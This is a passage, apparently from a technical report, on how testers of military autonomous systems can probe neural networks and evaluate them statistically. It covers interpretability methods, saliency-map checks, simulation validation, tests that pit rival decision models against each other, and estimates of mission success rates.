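The fourth family of methods uses activations, the numbers that a network's units pass to one another as it processes an input. Testers first train a probe, a simple model that estimates some quantity from the activations, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. So testers alter the activations to represent a different value and check whether the network's choice changes to match. If a vehicle on an open road brakes when testers alter its activations to represent an obstacle five metres ahead, the represented distance is a cause of braking.

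In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used this approach to find and change the plan of an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned by trial and error, and its designers gave it no explicit model of how moves change the board and no planning procedure.

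The researchers guessed that a plan would specify, for each square, whether and from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and whether and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. They trained probes on 3,000 games to read these facts from each square's 32 activations. On new games, the probes did far better than similar probes that saw only the board. The decoded directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the decoded plan became more accurate.

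To test whether the plan caused the behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added the probe's signal for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a signal for the correct direction at the start of the long one. When they altered the agent's own path, it took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of trials, depending on which layer of the network they changed. When they altered the path of a box, they succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent. Random signals of similar size worked in 28 to 34 per cent of trials for the agent's path and 4 to 32 per cent for the box's, though results varied widely between random signals.

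Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further and worked out much of how a similar agent builds its plan. The agent's activations form 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid out like the board. The researchers identified 59 that hold the future paths of the agent and boxes. Erasing the stored contents of those 59 cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3 per cent, so the unequal numbers explain only part of the difference.

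The researchers also found the weights that extend a path square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. By strengthening these weights by a factor of 1.4, they got the agent, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, to solve a 40-by-40 level. This was only one level, but it shows that researchers can use a correct account of the mechanism to work out what would help the agent far outside its training. Even so, 21 of the 96 channels remained hard to interpret.

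This family gives the strongest evidence about causes of the four, but it demands the most from testers. They need full access to the network, which developers often refuse, and a good guess about what the network might represent. Guessing is easy in Sokoban because the world is a small grid and the network's activations have the same layout. Nobody has a comparable list of candidate concepts for a vehicle crossing open country. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence of planning in a version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment learns to plan.

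### Controlled tests of the methods

Testers usually can't check an explanation, because they don't know what the network relies on. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) notes that different attribution methods often disagree about the same input. Testers can't tell which method is right from how plausible its explanation looks. Researchers have therefore built cases in which they know what the network relies on.

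*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested a minimum requirement, that a network's saliency maps should change when someone destroys what the network has learned. In one test, the researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. In the other, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that there was no real relationship to learn. Plain gradients and GradCAM, which marks broad regions of the image, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps barely changed however many layers the researchers randomized, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any learning.

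The failure may reflect the test images as well as the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. But passing shows only that a map depends on the network, not that it marks the right cue.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) later tested that directly in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a false cue to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. Then they added the cue to images of other classes and counted how often the network switched its answer to the class that had carried the cue in training. A rate above 85 per cent showed that the network relied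 on the cue. They also trained normal networks, which switched less than 10 per cent of the time.

When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at images that contained it, the saliency maps highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, the maps' similarity to a perfect answer was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 is a complete match. But the maps also highlighted the tag for normal networks that ignored it, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. On the dog photographs, plain gradients scored 0.71 for the network that used the tag and 0.76 for the one that didn't, so a tester who saw these maps would have concluded that both networks used the tag.

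None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background. They also could not conclusively expose a false cue when the researchers looked only at images without it, as an unsuspecting tester would. In a trial with 200 people, those who had not been told about the cue did not conclusively reject the faulty network, whichever explanation they saw. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure to dispute the general conclusion, and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues.

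Newer benchmarks have not removed the doubt. In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested nine methods on silhouettes of artificial birds made of parts such as wings, feet and a tail. They removed one part at a time and took the change in the network's output as that part's true importance. The network's training data also included birds with missing parts, so the removals did not create an unfamiliar kind of image.

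LIME separated important from unimportant areas well, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But its similarity to the true distribution of importance was only 0.29 out of 1, the lowest of the six methods tested on images, none of which scored above 0.38. LIME found the bird but not the part of the bird that mattered. For a military classifier, a similar result would show testers only that the network looks at the vehicle, which they would have hoped anyway.

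Results varied with the type of data. On sequences of measurements, RISE did best with a similarity of 0.52, while a version of SHAP scored 0.007. On tables with three columns, plain gradients reached 0.98. However, the benchmark favored gradients, because it defined a column's true importance as the effect of a very small change in it, which is almost exactly what a gradient measures. The low SHAP scores do not necessarily indicate mistakes either, because a Shapley value averages over many combinations and can therefore differ from the effect of a single removal.

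Two studies from October 2026 found that existing methods for explaining models can be unreliable. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used 100 pairs of texts, each differing by a known edit, to test whether SHAP could identify the internal features of a language model that the edit affected. SHAP did moderately well when the edit inserted something, scoring 0.79 where 0.5 is chance, but scored 0.52 when the edit removed something. *Hide and Seek* (2026) gave image classifiers an artificial shortcut at rates from 0 to 100 per cent, so that they relied less on the real content as the rate rose. None of three variants of an established method tracked this decline reliably across data sets. The paper's own method did, but other researchers have yet to repeat the comparison.

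Methods that work on activations also have a benchmark, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), which compared ways of locating a given variable inside five language models. The best method was supervised, meaning that researchers name the variable in advance and search for the activations that carry it. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features without this guidance, did no better than the raw activations. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a follow-up competition improved substantially on these results with more flexible, non-linear methods.

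Across these experiments, the methods are better for confirming a suspected problem than for finding an unsuspected one. But a tester who already suspects the hospital tag hardly needs a saliency map, because a simple experiment on behaviour is more trustworthy than any of the explanations Adebayo and colleagues tested. They first established which networks relied on the tag by adding it to other images and counting the changed answers.

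### What defence testers have to work with

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran a programme called Explainable AI from 2017 to 2021 to develop methods of this kind. In 2020, Porter and colleagues called its progress promising but noted that linking labelled features of an image to a network's inner layers was still very laborious and had mixed success. The programme had nevertheless brought one practical benefit, as researchers uncovered strategies in game-playing systems that were obviously too narrow to work beyond the training data.

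When the programme ended, its managers concluded in a published retrospective that there was no universal solution, because different users need different kinds of explanation. The software company Kitware collected results of the programme in an open-source toolkit, XAITK. The toolkit's saliency package has since become part of the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a Pentagon programme that supplies software to people who test AI. The package works mainly by masking images and includes RISE, so testers can apply it to a classifier whose developer won't share the weights. But it also has the limits of masking, and on the bird silhouettes RISE scored 0.57 at separating important from unimportant areas, not far above chance.

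It is unclear how well such tools work in real defence testing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, finds that researchers have rarely evaluated these methods with experts on deployed tasks, although such evaluations are often the most useful for decisions. Porter and colleagues also doubted that the defence workforce had the expertise, tools or training to analyse many systems this way.

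### The circular problem with simulation

All four families of methods need large numbers of realistic inputs. Testers compete for these with developers, who want the same data for training. Porter and colleagues suspect that even if testers could reuse training data, relabeling it would take great effort. For a classifier that only receives images, recordings from real missions are a good source if they come from the same kind of sensor the classifier uses. The sensor matters because a network can respond differently to images in another format or resolution.

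Testers need a simulation or a live trial for a machine that acts on what it sees, because its actions change what it sees next. For example, a drone that can't identify an object may fly around it for a better view, and a recording would not include that view.

Every simulation leaves something out, so to validate one, testers have to show that it reproduces everything that affects the system's choices. With a black box, they don't yet know what those things are, and they are running the simulation to find out. Porter and colleagues call this a catch-22. Suppose a mine clearer's network relies on faint cracks in dried soil, and the simulated soil has none. The network may fall back on the object's shape, and testers will conclude that it relies on shape, a mistake they can't detect within the simulation.

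Live trials would avoid this circularity, but they are expensive, and someone must first certify that the machine is safe to run on the test range, which requires predicting its behaviour. According to Porter and colleagues, the consensus in 2020 was to use simulation to obtain a limited safety release and then proceed to live trials. Some programmes scanned an entire test range with lasers to reproduce it in detail. This took great effort, the simulation could run slower than real time, and a range contains only a small part of the world's variety. Armed forces also have no equivalent to the large fleets that makers of self-driving cars can send onto public roads.

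The Sokoban researchers avoided this problem because a game agent's simulation is also its real environment. Porter and colleagues make the same exception for software that operates only in computer networks. For physical machines, testers can at least stage the same scene on the range and in the simulation, then compare the neural network's activations. A large difference would indicate that the simulation lacks something the neural network responds to, even if testers can't yet identify it. The comparison would reveal such gaps only in the scenes they staged.

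## Testing the model against the system's behaviour

Experiments on a learned system give testers a candidate model, which may be wrong. Before they rely on it, they try to refute it:

1. They ask whether a system that decides in this way could do its job at all.
2. They write down what the model predicts in stated conditions, and what its rivals predict.
3. They choose test points where those predictions differ.
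4. They run the system there and check whether a hardware fault caused any surprise.
5. They keep the model if its predictions hold. If not, they revise it and test the revision in new conditions.

The first step is a quick screening. Porter and colleagues point out that "a good model" can mean either that the model describes the system correctly or that it describes a good way of making decisions. Screening concerns the second meaning. It comes first because testers need much less evidence to show that a system will fail than to show that it will succeed. For instance, an expert can reject the car that relies on painted lines without a trial, because it would fail on gravel.

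If expert judgement is not enough, testers can run a simple simulation or compare the model with a decision process that already works. So far, only people and animals have decision processes with a long record of working. Drivers, for example, avoid collisions by tracking where objects are and where they will be. A vehicle that represents only their present positions is likely to pull out in front of a fast car. Testers can also check whether developers trained the system on a task as complex as the real one. Vision systems trained on flat, still images often fail to recognise an object from a new angle, but systems trained on moving, three-dimensional scenes don't have this problem.

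Screening depends on the model being correct. If testers are wrong about the painted lines, they will reject a sound design, so it is worth making one run on an unpainted road before sending the system back.

A prediction needs to be specific enough that a test could prove it wrong. "The car will cope with ramps" is too vague, but "The car will stop before a ramp laid across the road in at least nine runs out of ten" can be tested. Writing the prediction down beforehand keeps testers from adjusting the explanation to fit the result.

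### Testing where the models disagree

Suppose testers have two rival models of a classifier that reports vehicles in images. Under model A the classifier uses the vehicle's shape, and under model B it uses the presence of a road. Each model predicts that the classifier will answer "vehicle" with probability 0.95 when the model's cue is present and 0.05 when it is absent. The correct answer is "vehicle" whenever the shape is present.

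The two cues agree in 98 per cent of the test images, because most vehicles are on roads and most images without a vehicle have no road. Under A, the classifier's accuracy is 95 per cent. Under B, it is 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 93.2 per cent. With 200 images, testers would expect about 190 correct answers under A and 186 under B. Chance typically shifts such a count by three or four, so they can't tell the models apart. They would need about 1,000 images to do so with reasonable reliability from accuracy alone.

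If testers instead build a test set in which the cues conflict half the time, accuracy is still 95 per cent under A but falls to 50 per cent under B.

Even one conflicting image is strong evidence. If the classifier answers "vehicle" for a truck in an open field, that answer had probability 0.95 under A and 0.05 under B, so the odds shift by a factor of 19 in favour of A. Occasionally the classifier will err and shift them by 19 the other way. If p and q are the probabilities of "vehicle" under the true model and its rival, the average gain from one image, on a logarithmic scale, is

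D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

For the truck in the field, D = 0.9 × ln 19 = 2.65, which multiplies the odds by about 14. Starting from even odds, testers need about three conflicting images to reach 1,000 to 1. When the cues agree, p = q and D is zero, so even a difficult image doesn't help testers choose between A and B.

A representative test set may contain no useful images. If 2 per cent of images conflict, the chance that a set of 100 contains none is 0.98^100, or 13 per cent. A set of 200 contains four on average, and testers will learn more from the answers to those four than from the accuracy on all 200.

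Conflicting images are most useful where the classifier is otherwise reliable. Suppose that at long range each model predicts "vehicle" with probability 0.6 when its cue is present and 0.4 when it is absent. Each conflicting image then shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and testers need about 85 of them instead of three.

Porter and colleagues recommend this approach in general terms. Because tests can refute a model but cannot prove it, testers gain little from retesting the middle of the operational space or testing points where competing models agree. Defence testers usually choose test points to reduce statistical error, but other fields have methods for choosing the points that best distinguish between competing models.

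### Systems that use both cues, or a third

The calculation compares only A and B, and the classifier may fit neither. It might accept either cue, or it might need both. Ignoring occasional errors, the four possibilities give these answers:

| What the classifier uses | Truck in a field | Empty road |
|---|---|---|
| Shape (model A) | Vehicle | No vehicle |
| Road (model B) | No vehicle | Vehicle |
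| Either cue | Vehicle | Vehicle |
| Both cues together | No vehicle | No vehicle |

If testers show the classifier only trucks in fields, they will conclude that it fits model A when it actually accepts either cue, and that it fits model B when it actually needs both. Three such images could give them odds of 6,859 to 1 in favour of the wrong model. Testers also need images in which the cues conflict the other way.

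The classifier may also use a third cue that nobody has listed, such as the shadow under a vehicle. Suppose testers show it 20 conflicting images, and it answers as A predicts on 15 of them. The odds in favour of A over B are then about six trillion to one. But A predicted about 19 matches, and if A were correct, 15 or fewer would occur only 0.3 per cent of the time. A is far better than B but still wrong, so testers have to check how well the winning model predicts as well as whether it beats its rivals.

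In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues published a similar test of real image classifiers, using images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Convolutional neural networks, which are widely used for images, usually named the texture, while people usually named the shape. Many researchers concluded that the networks relied on texture.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes that conclusion. The texture in those images often included colour and pieces of outline, and it covered the background as well as the object, which made it the stronger signal. A network may also follow the more conspicuous cue when two cues conflict without depending on it in ordinary images. The researchers therefore weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs. A standard network kept 80 per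 cent of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83 per cent when they cut the image into a coarse grid and shuffled the pieces, which disrupts the overall shape. When they shuffled a finer grid, which also breaks up local shapes, the network kept only 28 per cent of its accuracy, while people kept 76 per cent of theirs.

That comparison was not quite even because, by the researchers' own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, whereas the finer shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. It is clear that the network relies on local shape, but less clear that it doesn't depend on texture. The researchers also found that networks trained on satellite and aerial images rely more on texture than those trained on ordinary photographs, so military testers can't assume that a result for one kind of image holds for another.

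*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the mixed images were hard for people and networks to recognise. When networks could choose from all their usual labels, they named the shape's category 4 per cent of the time and the texture's 21 per cent, so about three-quarters of their answers fitted neither cue. The usual score is the number of shape answers divided by the number of shape and texture answers combined. It leaves out all other answers, so a network that names the shape 8 per cent of the time and the texture 2 per cent gets the same score as one that names them 80 and 20 per cent of the time.

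A conflict test shows which of two cues the system follows when they disagree. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) explains that such a test does not measure how much ordinary recognition depends on each cue. Testers can better estimate that dependence by also removing each cue separately and counting every answer, including those that no model predicted. They should first confirm that people can recognise each cue in the altered images.

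### Sudden changes in behaviour

A surprising result might mean that the system's behaviour changes abruptly at that point, or that the testers' model was wrong all along. Porter and colleagues start from the second explanation, as they do for the car at the cliff, because a neural network probably processes the surprising case the same way as all the others.

The model d = g(u) may have the wrong information u or the wrong function g. Suppose testers think a car detects road edges by rising ground, but it drives over a low kerb. The car may respond to height but need a higher kerb than they thought, which would make g wrong. If it responds instead to the shadow that a kerb casts, u is wrong. Testers can tell which by varying the kerb's height in flat light, then varying the shadow while keeping the height fixed.

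Good behaviour can also show that a model is wrong. If the same car stops at a cliff, where the ground does not rise, testers shouldn't simply record a pass. The car may detect drops in a way they don't know about, or it may have stopped for a fence that other cliffs lack.

Sparrow and colleagues, also at IDA, expected autonomous systems to respond so nonlinearly to changes in their inputs that no statistical sample could guarantee adequate coverage. Porter and colleagues' argument does not remove this concern, since the output of a network's single function may itself change abruptly between similar inputs.

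A small change in a simulated vehicle's surroundings can abruptly change its behaviour. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) describes a vehicle that has to reach a waypoint without hitting obstacles or running out of fuel. Moving one obstacle from 0.80 to 0.79 on the map's scale made the difference between a collision and a safe return without reaching the waypoint, because it changed whether the vehicle tried a narrow channel or calculated that the way round was too long for its remaining fuel.

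A decision model can include a sudden change in behaviour. If testers know that a vehicle turns back when it estimates that the route needs more fuel than it has, they can predict roughly where its behaviour will change. Such a change is evidence against a model only if the model did not predict it.

The two views conflict in practice only when a system has so many jumps that no short description covers them. Testers can recognise such a system when each revision of their model explains the last surprise but fails to predict the next, so that the model merely lists past results. Neither IDA paper measured how many real systems are like this, so Porter and colleagues' advice is best treated as a starting assumption that testing can overturn.

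### Choosing test points as results come in

Defence programmes often design large test events years in advance. Testers trying to refute a model can't plan that far ahead, because each surprise changes what they need to test next. Porter and colleagues therefore recommend sequential design, in which testers use the results so far to choose the next test points.

It also saves trials. In the vehicle example, testers could show conflicting images one at a time and stop when the odds pass 1,000 to 1 in favour of either model. If one of the two models is correct, they would need 3.3 images on average and would choose the wrong model about once in 6,900 attempts. If they fixed the number of images in advance and took a majority vote, they would need nine to be at least as reliable. The saving is trivial for images but considerable for live trials that each take a day. Some statistical problems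 for defence use remained unsolved in 2020, including how to find out which categorical factors, such as terrain type, matter.

When there are many factors to vary, testers can let software choose the test points. The Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) looks for steep changes in simulated performance. Testers give it the conditions to vary, such as obstacle positions and ocean currents, and the scores for judging each run. The tool then works in two phases, according to Mullins and colleagues. In the first, it picks new runs where it predicts that results will vary widely and where there are few earlier runs nearby. In the second, it groups the runs by outcome and finds pairs of neighbouring runs with different outcomes. Such a pair can help testers see which small change in conditions altered the vehicle's decision.

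RAPT searches for changes in performance, but it accepts any score that testers can calculate from a run. To find where a decision model's predictions fail, testers could score each run by whether the system did what the model predicted. RAPT would then search for the edges of the region where the model predicts correctly.

Random variation limits the search. Mullins and colleagues tried the tool on artificial test functions with increasingly blurred boundaries. It still found slightly blurred boundaries better than evenly spread runs did, but when the blurring was heavy it had no clear boundary to follow and spread its own runs evenly.

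The tool also varies only the conditions that testers give it. If a classifier responds to a shade of red and colour is not one of those conditions, the search will not reveal it. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends boundary search even for AI components that nobody fully understands, provided the simulation is representative enough. Porter and colleagues were more cautious, and noted that RAPT and similar tools were not necessarily intended for neural networks. Both positions are reasonable, because the search works without access to a network's interior, but a network is more likely than a set of rules to depend on a condition that testers left out.

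Haugh and colleagues add that an automated search can find weaknesses that don't matter. A failure that occurs only in heavy rain at −40 °C doesn't need fixing, because heavy rain doesn't fall at that temperature.

### Alternating simulation and live trials

The department's guidebook recommends alternating between simulations, which cover many conditions but simplify them, and live trials, which are accurate but costly. Testers run a large batch of simulations, discard the conditions where the system obviously succeeds or fails, and run live trials in the rest. They start with single components, such as a target detector and its camera, and add others in later cycles until they are testing the whole system.

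Each live trial tests both the decision model and the simulation. Suppose the model predicts that a mine clearer will stop for a half-buried disc:

- If it drives on in the simulation and in the live trial, the decision model is probably wrong.
- If it drives on in the simulation but stops in the live trial, the simulation is probably wrong.
- If it stops in the simulation but drives on in the live trial, either the simulation lacks something that matters or the live equipment failed.

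Agreement between the decision model and the simulation is weak evidence if testers derived the model from that same simulation, because both may omit the same thing. According to the guidebook, a mismatch with accurate trials usually means the assumptions behind the large batch of simulation runs were flawed. Testers then have to fix the simulation and repeat the affected runs, including those that seemed to confirm the decision model.

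The guidebook also recommends running the system's actual software in the simulation where possible. This can limit the number of missions simulated, because some decision software works properly only at real-time speed. At that speed, a thousand ten-minute missions would take a week on one computer.

A simulation is rarely good or bad everywhere, so Porter and colleagues propose a method they call Bayesian discrepancy modelling. It uses live results to estimate, for each set of conditions, the probability that the simulation is close enough to reality. They give no equations, but a common way to set up such a problem is

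y(x) = s(x) + δ(x) + ε

where y(x) is the live result in conditions x, s(x) is the simulated result, δ(x) is the simulation's systematic error and ε is random variation between trials. Testers choose a tolerance t and calculate the probability that δ(x) lies between −t and t, given the live data.

Suppose the result is a vehicle's stopping distance, and testers can tolerate an error of two metres. In daylight, the simulation's error, estimated from live trials, is 0.3 metres with a standard error of 0.5, so the probability that the simulation is close enough is more than 99 per cent. At dusk, the estimated error is 1.5 metres with a standard error of 1, and the probability drops to 69 per cent. Testers can rely on simulated runs for daylight but need more live trials at dusk. If an error of three metres is acceptable for a particular use, the probability at dusk rises to 93 per cent without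 new data.

### Telling a fault from a wrong model

Unexpected behaviour counts against the decision model only if the system's choice caused it, rather than a fault such as a broken motor or brake. Even when the choice was wrong, the error may have begun at an earlier step. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a radar that alerts an operator to threats. If the operator misses a threat, the radar may not have detected it, the software may have misclassified it or classified it as not needing an alert, the alert may have been of the wrong type, or the operator may have overlooked the alert.

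With recorded inputs and internal data, testers can narrow this down in order:

1. They compare the sensor's recorded input with what was really there. If an obstacle is missing from the input, they look for a fault or a limit in the sensor.
2. They feed the same input to the software again. If the surprising choice recurs, it comes from how the software handles that input and not from a passing computer fault.
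3. They correct the input and run it once more. If the choice now matches the prediction, the bad input explains the surprise. If not, the decision model is wrong.

The second step is less conclusive if the software has memory or makes random choices. Testers then have to restore its internal state as well, or repeat the run many times.

When testers suspect that a sensor fault caused a model's prediction to fail, they can test that explanation with a further prediction. If a dirty lens caused the unexpected behaviour, cleaning it should restore the behaviour the model predicted. This check guards against blaming a sensor just to save a favoured model. A confirmed sensor fault means the failed prediction isn't evidence against the decision model, but the system as a whole still failed, and commanders need to know how it behaves with a dirty lens.

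The choice of score can make a system seem to behave unexpectedly when it has not. In one of the underwater simulations, Mullins and colleagues ran the same scenario repeatedly with random navigation errors. One run succeeded completely, another was safe but missed part of the mission, and a third completed the mission but entered a forbidden area. On a pass-or-fail score the vehicle seemed to behave differently each time, but its path had hardly changed. Its decisions were stable, and small errors about its own position were enough to change the result.

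The researchers then sorted the runs by continuous measures, such as the distance to the waypoint. As they increased the navigation error, the boundaries based on pass or fail became useless for separating the outcomes, while those based on the continuous measures stayed the same. The neighbouring runs that these measures picked out also differed in when the system decided to head for the recovery point. Testers of a decision model should therefore score what the system chose, and record separately whether the mission succeeded.

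### When to stop

According to Porter and colleagues, whether a model has passed enough tests depends on its purpose and on how much error its users can accept. They give no numerical rule. Testers should set the error tolerance before the trials begin, because afterwards they will be inclined to choose one that the model has already met.

Testers can reasonably stop testing when every plausible rival model has proved wrong where its predictions differed from the surviving model's, the surviving model has predicted new results within the tolerance, and the remaining doubts would not change how anyone uses the system. If two models differ only in the behaviour they predict on ice, and the machine will work only in deserts, testers can leave open which model is correct.

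The number of correct predictions testers need depends on the error rate they want to rule out. If the model is wrong in a fraction r of conditions, the chance that it predicts all n independent tests correctly is (1 − r)^n. After 59 correct predictions in a row, testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the model is wrong in less than 5 per cent of conditions. To lower that limit to 1 per cent, they need 299 in a row. These figures apply only to the range of conditions from which testers drew their tests at random, and only if the model stayed the same throughout. If testers revise the model after a failure, they have to start counting again, because they designed the revision to fit the results they already had.

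Testers may also have to stop without a usable model. If revised models keep failing in new conditions, testers can send the system back for redesign, restrict it to conditions they have tested directly, or look for a narrower model that holds in only part of the operational space. A mine clearer whose choices are predictable on dry, open ground may still be useful there, even if testers can't predict what it will do in a wet forest.

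## Predicting performance in conditions that were not tested

A decision model that has held up in testing predicts what a system will choose. Commanders also want to know how often the system will succeed in untested conditions. To estimate this, testers split the task into steps and use the model to identify the conditions that affect each step. They then measure each step's success rate under those conditions and combine the rates, weighting each condition by how often they expect it on the new mission.

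### A chain of steps

Suppose a drone has to detect a vehicle, classify it and take the right action. In tests it detects 98 per cent of vehicles, classifies 95 per cent correctly and acts correctly 97 per cent of the time. If errors at different steps are independent, it completes the whole task in about 90 per cent of cases (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97). The success rate falls further as steps are added. Porter and colleagues break the destruction of a target into six steps (detect, identify, track, locate, engage and destroy). Six independent steps that each succeed 95 per cent of the time would all succeed only 74 per cent of the time.

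Suppose that, according to the decision model, the drone relies on the contrast between a vehicle and its background. Testers sort their results by contrast and find that all the detection and classification errors occurred in the 20 per cent of cases with low contrast. The drone missed 2 per cent of all vehicles and misclassified 5 per cent, so it missed 10 per cent of the low-contrast vehicles and misclassified 25 per cent of them.

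| Step | All test cases | Normal contrast | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Classify | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Act | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Product | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.65 |

A mission flown wholly in low contrast will succeed about 65 per cent of the time. For any other mission, testers use

P(success) = Σ over z of P(z) × p_detect(z) × p_classify(z) × p_act(z)

where z is the level of contrast and P(z) is the share of the mission flown at that level. A mission with half its cases in low contrast would succeed 81 per cent of the time.

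Without a model that includes contrast, testers would have predicted 90 per cent for all these missions. They could have sorted the results by every condition they had recorded, but with dozens of conditions, some would have correlated with the errors by chance.

### Attaching uncertainty

Each success rate comes from a limited number of trials. If the rates are independent, the relative standard error of their product is approximately

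√[ Σ (1 − p_i) / (n_i p_i) ]

where p_i is the success rate of step i and n_i is the number of trials behind it. Suppose the testers ran 200 trials, 40 of them in low contrast, and used all 200 to estimate the rate for the action step. The 95 per cent interval for a low-contrast mission then runs from about 52 to 79 per cent. Three-quarters of the variance comes from classification, so testers gain most by adding trials of that step. With 160 low-contrast classification trials instead of 40, the interval narrows to between 56 and 75 per cent.

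The same formula applied to all test cases together gives an interval from 86 to 94 per cent, which excludes 65 per cent, the correct prediction for a low-contrast mission. The interval accounts for chance variation between trials, but not for a mission with a different mix of conditions from the tests.

When more than one decision model fits the test results, testers can show their uncertainty by calculating a prediction from each. Suppose all the low-contrast trials also took place at long range, so that either condition could have caused the errors. For a low-contrast mission at short range, the model that attributes the errors to contrast predicts 65 per cent success, and the model that attributes them to range predicts 97 per cent. Reporting both figures and the reason they differ is more useful to a commander than reporting the average of 81 per cent, which neither model predicts.

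A prediction is more convincing if testers commit to it before they see the result. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) describes a strict test of this kind, in which researchers fixed their hypotheses and decision rules in time-stamped protocols before they generated any image. They trained monitoring software to infer how a detector behaves and evaluated it in 142 conditions absent from the training data, then froze the software and evaluated it in 710 more. The new conditions could lie between known ones or combine kinds of image degradation that never occurred together in training.

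### How often an alarm is right

A measured error rate can mislead even if it stays the same on the new mission. Porter and colleagues describe a machine that goes ahead of advancing troops and reports whether a route is mined. In tests on 100 mined routes and 100 clear ones, it raises an alarm on 99 of the mined routes (a sensitivity of 99 per cent) and correctly passes 95 of the clear ones (a specificity of 95 per cent). A naive analyst would call it 97 per cent accurate.

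Troops who receive an alarm need to know how likely it is that the route is mined. By Bayes' theorem,

P(mined | alarm) = s b / [s b + (1 − c)(1 − b)]

where s is the sensitivity, c is the specificity and b is the base rate, the share of all routes that are mined. If one route in ten is mined, an alarm is right 69 per cent of the time. If one in a hundred is, the figure drops to 17 per cent, because 1,000 routes produce about 10 correct alarms and 50 false ones. A report that a route is clear is still much safer to act on. About one in 860 of those routes is mined at the higher base rate, and one in 9,400 at the lower.

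Tests don't have to reproduce the real base rate, because analysts can apply it afterwards. If the rate is unknown, Porter and colleagues recommend calculating the result for a range of plausible values. They also advise developers to consider realistic proportions in the training data, since a signal that is informative when half the routes are mined may be useless when only one in a hundred is.

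This correction assumes that the sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new area, and testers need the decision model to judge whether they will. Suppose the machine responds to metal and the new area is full of scrap. If the specificity falls to 80 per cent, an alarm will be correct only 35 per cent of the time, even if one route in ten is mined.

### Trials without a failure

A long run of successes limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, just as a run of correct predictions limits a model's error rate, and the same numbers apply. With 95 per cent confidence, 59 trials without a failure put the rate below 5 per cent, 299 put it below 1 per cent, and 2,995 put it below 0.1 per cent. At ten minutes per trial, the last of these would take three weeks of continuous testing. If one trial fails, testers need about 4,740 in total to support the same 0.1 per cent limit.

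This limit also holds only for the mix of conditions sampled. If 30 of the 2,995 trials took place in snow, the limit for a mission flown entirely in snow is 9.5 per cent, almost a hundred times the limit for the full mix. If no trials took place in snow, the trials alone provide no limit for it.

If a decision model indicates that the system uses no information that snow affects, testers can apply the 0.1 per cent limit to snow without further trials. But that argument is only as strong as the evidence for the model, and a run of 59 correct predictions is far too short to support a claim about one failure in a thousand.

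### From a prototype to the fielded system

Testers often start with a prototype, so they also have to predict how later versions will perform. In *Pairing Bayesian Methods and Systems Theory to Enable Test and Evaluation*, Wach, Krometis and colleagues (2022) propose doing this with a Bayesian network that links the outcomes of successive tests by conditional probabilities. They ran the same vision software on a cheap drone with a 5-megapixel camera, which represented a prototype, and a more expensive one with a 21-megapixel camera, which represented an early production model. The drones stood side by side and watched the same street for cars, which stood in for attackers in the real mission.

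The researchers explain the method but give no numerical results, so the figures here are hypothetical. Suppose the expensive drone detects 98 per cent of the cars that the cheap one detects and 60 per cent of those it misses. If the cheap drone then detects 80 per cent of cars at a new site, testers would expect the expensive one to detect about 90 per cent (0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.60), without flying it there.

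The last inference, from performance on cars in a street to performance on attackers in the field, is the hardest to check by measurement. Testers have to use the decision model to justify it. If the software recognises cars by their wheels, for example, the street trials give little evidence of how well it will recognise people on foot.

### Measuring how far a condition lies from the tested ones

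Combinatorial coverage measures how many combinations of factor values a set of tests includes. With ten factors at five levels each, there are almost ten million full combinations but only 1,125 pairs of values. Each trial covers 45 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen trials can cover all 1,125. This is enough only if the system's behaviour depends on single factors and pairs, not on three or more factors acting together.

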